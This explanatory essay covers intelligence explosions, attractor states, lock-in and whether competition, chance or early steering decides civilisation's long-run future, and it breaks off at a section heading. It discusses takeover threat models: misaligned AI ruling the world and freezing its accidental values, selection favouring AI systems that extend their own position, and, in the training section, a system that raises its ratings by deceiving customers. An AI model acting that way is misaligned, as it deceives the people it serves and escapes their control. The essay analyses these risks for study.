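# Attractor states in an intelligence explosion: whether early steering, selection or chance decides the long-run outcome

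## Intelligence explosions, attractors and lock-in explained

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, so that capability rises far faster than before. It could compress centuries of change into a few years or decades, and may leave civilisation in a condition that lasts for millions of years. Competition might determine that condition by favouring whatever grows fastest. Chance might determine it, if the first dominant AI systems happen to acquire values that nobody chose and then spread them. Or people might determine it through early choices, made before or during the explosion. Each view has defenders, and they share the concepts of attractors, path dependence and lock-in, which come from mathematics and economics and which different authors use in different senses.

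### How AI could speed up its own development

The idea goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), in which the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He did not try to guess how later machines would work, since machines would be designing them.

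*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, splits Good's loop into three. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms and data used to train AI. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the design work of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, so the same number of factories makes better chips, which run more and better AI. In the chip production loop, robots mine the materials and build and run the factories, so the number of chips grows as well.

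| Loop | Main delay | Odds that progress keeps accelerating | Room before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | About 50% | About 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Many months to refit factories and print chips | About 65% | About 6 |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | About 80% | About 5, or 14 with all the sun's energy |

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The last column measures effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for how efficiently software uses it. Forethought calls these numbers very rough, and the odds don't account for human obstacles such as regulation or conflict.

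Software will probably go first, because the work is wholly virtual and AI companies can generate the data they need to automate it. The other loops would then add to it. Forethought puts the odds of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology together and about 90% for all three, so a fizzle in software would not rule out a slower explosion later. (Which kind comes first also affects who gains power.)

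Much depends on how quickly research runs into diminishing returns. Suppose that each doubling of total research effort yields r doublings of software efficiency, and that more efficient AI supplies proportionally more research. Each doubling of efficiency then takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. Forethought quotes a central estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and small differences within that range greatly change the outcome. If the first doubling takes three months and r is 1.2, every later doubling takes about 11% less time than the one before, and forty doublings, enough to use up the twelve orders of magnitude, take about two and a quarter years. If r is 0.8, every later doubling takes about 19% longer than the one before, and the fortieth alone would take two centuries. This simple model ignores delays such as training time, which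 would lengthen the fast case.

AI has already begun to speed up AI research. METR, an independent evaluator, studied internal evidence at the AI company Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to a summary by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026; "RSI" is recursive self-improvement), capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the gain. METR observed no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

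Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of the overall pace of progress implies a much larger speed-up in researchers' work, perhaps tenfold. Their labour is only one input alongside computing power, and they use up the easy discoveries faster at the higher pace. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra's naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. It is far from certain that it will compound, because newly automated research gives an initial boost even when r is below 1. The doubling alone therefore does not show whether r for the software loop is above or below 1.

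### Attractors and basins

A fast process still has to end up somewhere. Mathematicians who study systems that change over time call a state, or a narrow set of states, an attractor if the system moves towards it and then tends to stay in it. The basin of attraction consists of all the starting points from which the system ends in the same attractor. A simple example with two attractors describes the system by one number, x, which changes at the rate

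dx/dt = x − x³

The rate is zero at −1, 0 and +1, so a system placed exactly at any of these points stays there. The rate is positive between 0 and 1, so x rises, and negative above 1, so x falls. Every positive starting point therefore leads to +1, and by symmetry every negative one leads to −1. These two points are the attractors, and 0 is the boundary between their basins. Even the slightest disturbance moves a system at 0 toward one of the attractors.

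If the system is at x = −0.05, a push of 0.1 carries it across the boundary to +0.05, and it ends at +1 instead of −1, so a difference of 0.1 has grown to 2. At x = 1, a push of the same size, down to 0.9, has no lasting effect, and after three units of time the system is back at 0.9997. Only a push of more than 1 would move it out of the basin.

For the same reason, a later push has to be larger. A system that starts at 0.05 needs a push of just over 0.05 to send it the other way. After one unit of time the push has to exceed 0.13, after two 0.35, and after three 0.71. This illustrates the case for early steering, which means deliberate action, before or during an intelligence explosion, meant to change which long-run state civilisation reaches. But the push needed depends on the distance from the boundary, and time is only a proxy for that distance. If civilisation is already at 0.8, acting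 today achieves little. And if there is just one attractor, as with dx/dt = 1 − x, a push changes only how soon the system gets there.

Philosophers who write about the far future have borrowed the word "attractor" and use it more loosely. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) define a persistent state as a set of conditions such that, once the world is in it, the expected time until it leaves is extremely long. An earlier draft used the term "attractor states", but their definition does not require that the world tend to move towards such a state. Their clearest example is human extinction, and they count humanity's survival as another. Futures controlled by a superintelligent AI also qualify, because such a system would not age and could copy itself.

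Greaves and MacAskill respond to what they call the washing-out hypothesis, the idea that the expected effects of present actions decay so fast that the near-term ones matter most. They argue that effects need not wash out if the world might soon settle into one of several persistent states of unequal value and something people do now changes the odds of each. Whether the world has that structure is an empirical question, which they do not settle with this abstract argument.

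### Path dependence by chance

In the equation, the starting point determines everything that follows. Real histories also involve luck, and a model from probability theory shows how luck can lead to a permanent outcome. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with one more ball of the same colour, and repeats this forever. Each draw makes that colour more likely to be drawn next time.

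This is Pólya's urn, and Pemantle (2007) gives the main result in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*. With probability 1, the share of red balls settles at a fixed value, but that value is random. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. After n draws, every number of red draws from 0 to n is equally likely. For example, after two draws, the probability of two reds is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, the probability of two blues is the same, and the probability of one of each is the remaining 1/3.

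Early draws matter much more than later ones. The first draw moves the red share from 1/2 to either 2/3 or 1/3, and if it is red, the chance that red ends up in the majority rises from 50% to 75%. If eight of the first ten draws are red, that chance is about 97%. The thousandth draw moves the share by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If the urn is 80% red at this stage, the imbalance is due to chance, though someone seeing the urn for the first time might think red balls have an advantage. This is an example of path dependence, in which the final outcome depends on earlier events that could easily have gone another way. As Pemantle notes, researchers in many fields have rediscovered the effect, and economists named it "lock-in".

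A small change to the rule can undo all of this. In a variant called Friedman's urn, each draw also adds some balls of the other colour. Even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and only one of the other, the red share still converges to exactly one half. Given unlimited time, that small, steady addition erases any early lead. Stronger reinforcement has the opposite effect. *The three faces of entropy for complex systems* (2017) describes urns in which one colour takes over completely, and finds that at intermediate strengths random early events decide whether this happens. Anyone who argues that accidents in an intelligence explosion will have lasting effects therefore has to show that no similar process steadily erases them.

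### Why civilisation might settle at all

Civilisation could eventually settle into a stable state, even though its flux throughout recorded history may seem a good reason to expect more change. The philosopher William MacAskill illustrates this in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) with a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but still comes to rest in a slot. The analogy shows that past flux is compatible with settling later, but it gives no positive reason to expect settling.

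*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), also from Forethought, gives a more general argument for this. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all human work at least as well and as cheaply as people. The argument does not depend on AI. If there is a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, entry becomes nearly certain over enough years.

If a state has no exit and the chance of falling into it is 1% per year, the chance of still being outside it after n years is 0.99ⁿ. That chance is about one half after 69 years and about 0.00004 after 1,000 years, by which time over 99.99% of runs are in the state. Cutting the yearly chance to 0.01% only delays this to about 100,000 years, and life on Earth could last for many millions.

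The arithmetic can fail if the yearly chance of entering the state falls over time. If it starts at 1% and halves every century, about 24% of runs never enter the state. Finnveden and colleagues reply that if stable states that now seem fairly likely become permanently very unlikely, then at least some minimal stabilisation has already taken place. This reply works, but the stability may be limited. A world that has permanently ruled out global dictatorship, for example, could stay open in almost every other respect.

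Even when the argument succeeds, it does not show which state to expect. Suppose civilisation has a 0.9% chance each year of entering one state without exit and a 0.1% chance of entering another. It ends up in the likelier state in 90% of runs. Doubling the smaller rate would raise the other state's share from 10% to about 18%, and early steering, in this model, is an attempt to change the rates. The argument also does not show whether the state is a good one, because a state lasts when nothing leads out of it, and that is as true of extinction as of a free society that defends itself well.

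It is also unclear whether any state other than extinction is permanent. If the yearly chance of entering a state is 1% and the yearly chance of leaving it is 0.1%, about 91% of runs are in that state at any late date, but each stay lasts only 1,000 years on average. For stays to average a million years, the yearly chance of leaving from all causes combined, including war, rebellion, error and changes of heart, would have to fall to one in a million, which no human institution has come close to achieving.

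Finnveden and colleagues think that AGI could make such institutions feasible, for instance by preserving exact copies of the minds that run them. They think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, barring contact with aliens. They concede that they have no argument that identifies and rules out every source of value drift, which is unintended change over time in what an agent or institution pursues.

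### What "lock-in" means

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), a book on risks to humanity's future, applies the term when key aspects of civilisation's future "are almost impossible to change". Finnveden and colleagues quote this definition but choose not to use it, because whether change is possible depends on who would make it. For example, if a society's rulers are AI systems built to dislike certain reforms, they have the power to carry out those reforms but never will, so it is unclear whether change is possible there.

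By their own definition, a feature of the long-run future becomes locked in at some time if there was notable uncertainty about it before, and afterwards a much smaller set of outcomes has any real probability. The probabilities are roughly those that a hyper-informed observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours, while still treating things like the weather as random. Extinction counts as a lock-in event, as does the moment when independent groups send colonists in so many directions that global coordination becomes permanently impossible. The three acknowledge a drawback, which is that the definition puts a rash decision to freeze one person's current opinions in the same class as a thoughtful society that remains open to argument but has reflected for so long that it will probably not change its mind.

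MacAskill considers this the best definition available but finds the word "lock-in" awkward. It suggests that no one can change course, whereas in many of the central cases the people in power could but do not want to. It also suggests that things stay the same. If the United States or China came to dominate the world after the arrival of superintelligence, its system of government might change dramatically over time, yet the long-run future could still depend on which country had become dominant.

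MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence". It covers effects that could easily not have happened, are expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifespan, and change the expected value of the far future. This definition doesn't sharply separate lock-in from weaker path dependence, and MacAskill is content with that.

The three definitions of lock-in give different results for a Pólya's urn that is 80% red after a thousand draws. Someone could still add a sack of blue balls, so it is hard to call the urn locked in by Ord's test. By Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's test, it is locked in if nobody is likely to do that, because the probable final shares now lie within a few points of 80%. For MacAskill, it also matters whether red and blue differ in value, since otherwise no one has reason to care about the lasting effect of the early draws. The distinction matters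 because the objection that a future regime could reform itself counts against lock-in in Ord's sense but does not address how likely reform is.

### Five claims about the long run, and an accident

*AGI and Lock-in* opens with five claims that someone might make about intelligent life over the next millions or trillions of years:

- **Extinction.** Humanity will almost certainly die out within a million years.
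- **Darwinian fitness.** Life will spread through the stars, and selection will shape it until it is as good as possible at reproducing.
- **Moral convergence.** Reflection will reliably lead intelligent beings to some particular higher goal, such as the happiness of all creatures.
- **Permanent unpredictability.** At no point will anyone be able to foresee what intelligent beings will choose over the following thousand years.
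- **Contingent stability.** Civilisation could hold many of its features steady for millions or trillions of years, in many different shapes, so the long run depends on what happens early.

The long-run outcome is already more or less fixed if extinction, Darwinian fitness or moral convergence will decide it, and it will never be fixed if choices remain permanently unpredictable. Finnveden and colleagues argue that contingent stability will be feasible with AGI, not that it will happen. They think permanent unpredictability is unlikely, but allow that someone could reasonably consider any of the other outcomes probable.

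"What happens early" includes accidents as well as deliberate choices, and AI makes one kind of accident a serious possibility. Nobody yet has a solution to the alignment problem, the problem of controlling what an advanced AI system intends and does. Finnveden and colleagues warn that if developers keep building more numerous and more capable systems without one, misaligned AI could end up ruling the world. The techniques that would let people preserve a constitution for a million years would work just as well for those systems, which would preserve whatever values training happened to leave in them.

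Contingent stability can be deliberate or accidental, so, setting extinction aside, there are five positions on what decides the outcome. People who expect competition to decide it think there is a single basin, in which the fastest-growing variants take over whatever anyone prefers and the effects of early pushes fade. People who expect chance to decide it think the process works roughly like Pólya's urn, with the values of the first dominant AI systems corresponding to the first few balls. Those who favour early steering think civilisation is now close to a boundary between basins, where a modest push can greatly change the outcome. Those who expect convergence think the process works like Friedman's urn, in which a weak but steady pull, here the pull of better arguments, cancels the accidents of history. Finally, some people think the future never settles, because civilisation can leave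 any state except extinction.

More than one of these positions could be partly right, because different features of the future could have different causes. For example, competition might determine how fast civilisation expands but leave open what it does with the resources it gains.

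## The view that competition decides the outcome

AI systems, companies and states grow at different rates. If those differences last, the fastest-growing ones will eventually make up most of the total. The argument that they will take over, whoever was in charge at the start, starts from this arithmetic.

### How selection works

Selection happens when a population changes because some variants grow or survive better than others. It requires variation (members differ), inheritance (copies or offspring resemble what they came from) and differential growth (some differences affect how fast a variant spreads). It does not require genes, and Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems can meet all three conditions. Developers build many different models, base new models on old ones, imitate their rivals' successes and retire models that customers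 stop using.

Suppose one type grows by a fraction s more per generation than another. Each generation then multiplies the ratio of the fast type to the slow type by 1 + s, so after n generations

ratio = starting ratio × (1 + s)ⁿ

The fast type makes up half the population when the ratio reaches 1. If it starts at one in a million, reaching that point takes ln(1,000,000) / ln(1 + s) generations, which is about 1,390 for a 1% advantage and about 145 for a 10% advantage. With the 1% advantage, it stays below 1% of the population for more than 900 generations, so an observer during that time would probably dismiss it.

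In Pólya's urn, a lucky early lead lasts because red and blue balls multiply equally well. Here one variant multiplies faster, so even a lead of a million to one disappears. Luck still matters while a variant is rare. In the standard model, where individuals leave a random number of offspring, a lone newcomer with a 1% advantage has only about a 2% chance of founding a lasting line. But if the same variant arises independently a hundred times, the chance that at least one line survives is above 85%, and luck then mostly affects when the variant takes over.

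A variant with a 1% advantage needs about 1,390 generations to grow from one in a million to half the population. For humans, whose generations last about 25 years, that is about 35,000 years. Minds that run on computers could spread far faster, because a copy needs no childhood and starts with all the skills of the original. If companies copied their best AI workers and replaced their worst once a week, 1,390 generations would take 27 years, and if they did so daily, less than four. A shortage of chips would limit the total number of minds, but the mix could still change just as quickly, since each new copy can take over the computer of a worker that did badly. Developers can also edit such minds directly instead of waiting for a useful mutation.

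### The cosmic commons

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson applied this reasoning to the settlement of space. In his model, colonists send out "seeds", ships that land at an "oasis" such as a star, build a colony there and launch more seeds. Whoever lands first owns the oasis, because property claims seem hard to enforce against ships moving at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Hanson asks what sort of colonists will be at the outer edge of the expansion after a very long time.

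If a colony at the edge launches 1,000 seeds and one in 500 survives the trip, two new colonies succeed it on average. A colony that launched earlier, with only 500 seeds, would still replace itself, and its seeds would reach the next stars first, so its descendants would become the new edge. Colonies can keep getting ahead by launching earlier until each leaves only one successor on average. In Hanson's notation, the colonists at the edge end up maximising x/T, the distance between stops divided by the time between generations, subject to G ≥ 1, where G is the expected number of seeds per colony that survive the trip. They travel at the highest average speed they can sustain, and any colony that spends resources on something else falls behind.

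The result is enormously wasteful. Colonists multiply greatly at each star and die in great numbers between stars. Those who fall behind hurry to catch up, leaving the region behind the edge nearly empty and its large resources unused. This happens even if nobody likes speed for its own sake at the outset, as long as colonists' values differ or can change, colonies are free to act on those values, unclaimed stars go to the first arrival, and the expansion lasts long enough for selection to take effect. Hanson notes that other assumptions would also be reasonable.

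The last assumption is the easiest to attack. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* assumes that colonists make short hops, so settlement takes many generations. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that ships able to cross very long distances would settle the universe in few generations, so internal competition might lead to different strategies. The arithmetic above supports this, since a 10% advantage compounded over ten generations raises a share of one in a million to only 2.6 in a million.

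### What competition can strip away

Competition has already changed human life once in a way that few people would have chosen. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives the example of farming. Farming produces more food on a given amount of land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies could support larger populations. When growing populations led farmers and hunter-gatherers to fight over land, the farmers tended to win. Hunter-gatherers gradually had to migrate, die or take up farming, and after thousands of years nearly everyone was a farmer. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they displaced. Jared Diamond called the adoption of farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but Assadi argues that it was not really a mistake, because nobody chose it.

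Early farmers left no written accounts of their lives, and Assadi offers this only as a plausible reading of the evidence. If this reading is right, competition can override people's preferences for thousands of years, and a way of life can spread across the world while making the people who live it worse off. But the industrial revolution later transformed farming societies, so the example does not show that competition leads to a permanent state.

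Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition among those who shape events leads to an outcome that hardly anyone would have chosen. Such a future could be good or bad. The definition excludes compromises that leave everyone partly dissatisfied, and competition that someone set up on purpose, such as elections or a regulated market. It counts only the preferences of the people who held power before the competition began, so a future can be evolutionary even if its inhabitants approve of it. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi says that the inhabitants will probably think their world reasonable, since many things work better when those involved want them that way.

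Nick Bostrom had described two such futures in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). In one, uploaded minds hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules for efficiency, until the economy is complex and productive but nobody in it is conscious. In the other, minds remain but stop playing, joking, dancing and making art. Humans may do these things partly to show off their qualities, and minds that could verify each other's abilities directly would not need them for that. Bostrom adds to Hanson's account the point that competition can remove what people value even while intelligence and wealth keep growing. He also concludes that under some conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent this.

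Hanson and Bostrom mostly describe populations in which some types replace others. Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) shows that similar losses can occur with nobody dying out. In one example, a thousand fish farms share a lake, and each earns $1,000 a month before pollution. Waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, and a filter that removes the waste costs $300 a month. If all the farms use filters, each earns $700. A farm that switches its filter off earns $999 while the rest earn $699, so each has a reason to switch off, but if they all do, they all earn nothing. Alexander generalises that wherever people compete for one thing and can gain an edge by sacrificing something else they value, those who make the sacrifice pull ahead and the others must follow or lose. Spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and voters, and coordination all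 slow this process. New technology can weaken the first three, and might either weaken or strengthen coordination.

Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* (2020) called the danger "value erosion". Researchers already worried that developers racing to build AI would skimp on safety. Dafoe pointed out that competition could erode any value that trades off against competitive performance, such as privacy or equality.

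Assadi asks whether value erosion would count as an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that destroys humanity or permanently and drastically curtails its potential. It could count even if life in the resulting world were worth living, as long as a far better world had been possible. Fitness and moral worth are different properties, and it would be strange if they matched perfectly. But they needn't be opposed, because evolution and competition produced much of what is good in the present world. Assadi leaves open how good or bad an evolutionary future would be.

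### Selection among AI systems and among institutions

Hendrycks's paper applied the argument, earlier made about the far future, to the AI industry. He argues that companies and armies under competitive pressure will hand more decisions to AI systems, because insisting on human approval at each step will slow them down. The systems that spread will be those that are useful to their operators and good at keeping and extending their own position, which may not be the ones that treat people well. Hendrycks expects selfish traits to be common in the survivors even if no developer intends them. But people choose which systems to copy, much as dog breeders choose which dogs to breed, and this weakens the argument. Selection will work against selfish behaviour if operators can see it and will give something up to avoid it, but it may not if they see only the results.

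*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues, 2025) argues, without assuming that AI is selfish, that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need human minds to spread. Once AI can fill these roles more cheaply, this dependence weakens. A government that draws most of its revenue from AI companies, for example, has less reason to care whether its citizens are educated or content, as has been true of some oil states. Institutions that keep humans in central roles out of loyalty will lose ground to those that do not.

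The systems also affect each other. Companies that no longer need workers can lobby for laws that suit them, and a state that no longer needs its citizens has less reason to resist. This can happen without anyone seizing power, even if each AI system does exactly what its operator asks. This is the paper's main addition to the case that competition decides the outcome, because it means that aligning individual AI systems might not be enough. But the argument assumes that people who still hold votes, shares and legal authority will fail to use them in time. They have an obvious interest in using them, and competitive pressure alone doesn't show that they can't.

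### Two routes to an unchosen future

Assadi describes two ways for competition to have permanent effects. One is a stable equilibrium. Farming societies gave way because new technology changed what was advantageous. If civilisation reaches technological maturity, the point at which nearly every possible technology has been invented, no such change will happen again, and the practices that win under those conditions can remain dominant indefinitely.

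Competition can also decide the outcome by changing values, even if the competition is temporary. Suppose that digital minds do most of the work and make most of the decisions, and that a century of competition favours those with more focus, more joy in work or more fear of failing. These minds might lose traits that don't help them at work, which could include an interest in music, much as whales lost the legs they no longer used. If they later form a world government and end the competition, they will choose freely, but competition will already have shaped the values that guide their choices. Ending the competition late therefore doesn't undo its effect on values, and anyone who wants the present generation's values to count would have to act before that effect takes hold.

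### Why present freedom may mislead

Modern life seems to offer plenty of evidence against this view. Rich people have few children. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and cleaner, and they do not collapse. Constitutions and religions last for centuries without obviously being the most competitive.

In *This is the Dream Time* (2009), Hanson argues that the present is a brief exception, in which people can act on false beliefs and impractical values because they are rich enough to survive the consequences. They are rich because income has grown faster than population, but income can't keep growing this way forever. If it doubled every century, it would grow by a factor of about 10³⁰⁰⁰ in a million years, and the galaxy has only about 10⁷⁰ atoms. Population could then catch up, since some groups, such as the Hutterites,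 have many more children than their neighbours. Hanson expects such groups to outgrow the economy until most people live near subsistence, though "basically happy", unless strong central controls prevent it.

In the Hear This Idea interview, Assadi calls the step about population debatable and recommends a research note arguing that inherited fertility is not enough to keep a population growing. Children can leave the group they were born into, and many do. The argument for population growth is stronger for digital minds, because a few owners who want more copies are enough to fill all the available computers.

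Rapid technological change is another reason selection looks weak today. A practice that gives a 1% advantage per generation gains only about 4% on its rivals in a century, and by then new technology may reward something else. Assadi notes that the best institutions for one level of technology do not have time to spread before the next level arrives. If progress slows or stops, selection can have a larger effect because the best institutions have more time to spread.

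Faster copying alone does not change this, because the effect depends on how many generations fit between upheavals, and an intelligence explosion would shorten both the generations and the gaps between upheavals. Specialised adaptations might therefore not develop until technology matures. But selection could strengthen traits that are useful in almost any environment, such as a drive to acquire resources, throughout the explosion.

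### Hanson on lock-in and cultural drift

Hanson's review of *What We Owe the Future*, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), also criticizes the main rival view, MacAskill's argument that values adopted in the next few centuries could shape the entire future. Hanson replies that MacAskill mixes up two processes. An immortal power with fixed values might take over the world and forbid any deviation, or competition in a stable universe might gradually make the fittest values the most common. Values stop changing in both cases, but only a takeover would let early choices determine which values survive.

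MacAskill's case for a takeover relies on AGI being immortal and easy to copy. Hanson answers that immortal beings can compete with one another indefinitely, so immortality does not put any of them in charge. Long lives do not guarantee stable values either. Companies, cities and nations can outlive all their members, but their goals often change greatly. Software does not age, but people keep changing it and it tends to decay. Hanson concludes that MacAskill needs a single AI that improves itself so fast that it overpowers everyone else, a scenario known as "foom", and considers that unlikely. Hanson estimates that even a power that ruled Earth's civilisation for a very long time would meet alien rivals in about a billion years.

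The argument about takeover is sound, because durability alone does not defeat rivals. The analogies about values are weaker. Unlike a nation, an AGI might compare itself with a stored copy and reset if it had drifted, as both Assadi and Finnveden et al. point out. Software owners can already restore old versions, and they mostly change their programs because they want different ones. Hanson's doubts about speed also look somewhat weaker now, given METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace. But foom requires one system to get far ahead of all others, and several companies could all speed up and still compete.

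Hanson thinks competition could be limited, but he warns in the review that any central power strong enough to do this could also fix values in place, and probably much sooner than competition would. MacAskill would like humanity to spend a long time reflecting before committing to anything irreversible. Hanson fears that the bodies needed to protect that period would themselves fix values in place.

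In more recent writing, Hanson worries that competition is currently too weak. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes his central claim that cultures stay adaptive only if they have enough variety and face enough selection, relative to how fast their environment changes and they drift on their own. *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* outlines a 2024 talk that draws a parallel with biology, where Hanson holds that selection between species matters more than selection within them. In the last few centuries, the number of separate cultures has dropped sharply, and famine and war destroy fewer of those that remain.

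Songs and technologies still evolve well, because people in the same society can try different ones. Norms and status markers are harder to vary among people who live together, so they improve mainly when whole cultures compete. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson argues that norms and status markers are now probably becoming less adaptive, and cites falling fertility as one result. A shrinking population would eventually halt innovation, after a little more than 50 years' worth of progress at past rates. AI might arrive before then. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, Hanson is somewhat hopeful about that case. Most people who oppose giving markets more control over human life seem more willing to let markets shape AIs, and market competition might be strong enough to end the drift. He thinks people could prevent this either by loving AIs enough to shield them from the market or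 by hating them too much.

Hanson warned in October 2026 that civilisations may keep rising and falling indefinitely unless people find ways to drive adaptation other than mass death and fragmentation. This is hard to reconcile with the idea of a single destination. If norms can drift for centuries in a rich and unified world, the strength of selection varies, partly with how people organise themselves. Hanson would answer that drift is self-limiting, because societies that drift far enough shrink and others replace them. That holds only if other societies exist, and a world with one culture or one government has no outside group to take its place.

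### Does competition decide everything?

Competition exists, and nothing suggests that it will end by itself, but concluding that it decides everything requires several more steps.

Hanson has done the most to develop the case for selection, but he leaves room for early choices about coordination to matter. Hanson (2008) says that the mix of "personalities" among our descendants in space depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. Biologists can predict so much from selection alone because genes coordinate within a body and animals within a tribe, but there is little coordination on larger scales. A civilisation with a world government, strong agreements between its main powers, or technology that makes territory easy to defend might be harder to predict from selection alone. *This is the Dream Time* likewise allows that a few coordination choices in the present era could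 permanently change the options of later generations.

It is also wrong to assume that competition always has one winner. In the selection formula, s is constant, but in practice an advantage often depends on how many others already share it, as with a language or a technical standard. Suppose a newcomer is inherently 1% better, and that each type also gains up to 5% from being common, in proportion to its share. At a share of p, the newcomer's advantage in percentage points is

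1 + 5p − 5(1 − p) = 10p − 4

This is negative whenever p is below 40%. A newcomer that starts at one in a million dies out despite being better, while one that starts at 45% takes over. Competition then produces two basins with a boundary between them, as in the equation with attractors at −1 and +1, and an early push or an accident can decide the result. Someone who expects a single outcome has to argue that benefits of this kind will be small compared with inherent advantages. That may be true of ships racing to empty stars, where arriving first is nearly all that matters, but it is much less clear for laws, currencies or the values that AI systems use to decide whom to trust.

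Selection is also slow when the growth disadvantage is small. If a society gave up 0.001% of its growth per generation for the sake of art, an otherwise identical rival that started at one-millionth of its size would need about 1.4 million generations to catch up. Even if each generation lasted only a day, that would take nearly 4,000 years, long enough for people or their successors to notice and respond. A 10% sacrifice would let the rival catch up far sooner. What AI researchers call the strategy-stealing assumption depends on how much good values slow growth, and on whether their holders could avoid the slowdown by growing first and enjoying the proceeds later.

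If competition alone decides the outcome, people can do little to prevent value erosion. Assadi defines the tractability of the problem as the probability of value erosion if nobody tries to stop it, minus the probability if people do. The views of history that make value erosion likely are the ones on which leaders have little influence, so the problem is least tractable when the risk is highest. How much this should make us pessimistic about steering depends on how likely those views are. Effort could still matter a great deal if coordination can work or if competition has more than one possible winner.

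Finally, selection does not act on traits that do not affect growth. Two AI systems might be equally good at acquiring resources but have completely different aims for them. The formula then gives a constant ratio, so selection favors neither set of aims.

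## The view that chance decides which values get optimised

If two AI systems grow equally fast but pursue different ends, an accident might decide which ends prevail, because competition does not. Developers might train a powerful system whose goals nobody intended, and it might gain enough power for those goals to shape everything that follows. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute come closest to defending this view in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's central prediction, according to AI Frontiers' summary (2025), is that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it.

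The argument depends on four premises: that intelligence does not determine a system's goals, that training does not determine them, that a capable system keeps the goals it has, and that some such system comes to dominate.

### Intelligence does not fix goals

Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and intelligence here means roughly skill at prediction and planning. A superintelligent system could therefore devote itself to counting the grains of sand on one island. But a system with very little memory could not hold a complicated goal, and one with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

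Bostrom argues that a very intelligent mind could still pursue a pointless goal such as counting sand. He uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a person cares about pain on every day except future Tuesdays. This person may be irrational but could still plan very skilfully, always moving the pain to a Tuesday. Even if some moral truths motivate anyone who fully grasps them, a system could plan very well and still lack what it takes to grasp them.

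Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* argues for a narrower version of the thesis, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, including as physical machines. Both versions concern only which goals are possible, and Bostrom notes that the thesis does not imply that it is easy to give a system any particular goal. How likely a system is to have a given goal depends on how people build it.

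### Training leaves many goals open

Training adjusts a system until it behaves well on the cases developers check, and many goals can produce the same behaviour on those cases. A customer-service system with excellent ratings might aim to help customers, to please them, or to get high ratings. The difference shows only when the system finds a way to raise its ratings by deceiving people.

Fitting a curve to a few points raises the same problem. The rule f(x) = x passes through 1, 2 and 3 at x = 1, 2 and 3. So does

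g(x) = x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

for every value of c. At x = 10, f gives 10, but g gives 514 if c = 1 and −494 if c = −1. More checks at 1, 2 and 3 would not reveal the difference.

Yudkowsky thinks this is a worse problem for goals than for beliefs. Joe Carlsmith's *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024) quotes him arguing that reality "hits back" against false beliefs, because they lead to wrong predictions, but not against a goal that fits the training cases and goes wrong elsewhere. A system could therefore become more competent in new situations while nothing corrects what it is trying to do there.

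Soares adds that the first such minds will probably not have a clear goal. He expects a tangle of habits and drives, and thinks a mind's eventual direction will depend on how it resolves the conflicts between them. If so, accidents can affect the outcome after training as well as during it.

However, the number of goals that fit the data does not show how likely a bad one is, because neural network training favours some solutions over others. Similarly, many curves pass through the three points, but most fitting methods would return the straight line because they favour simple answers. To show that a bad goal is likely, one would also have to show that training favours unwanted goals, or at least doesn't favour the intended one.

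### Why an accident would last

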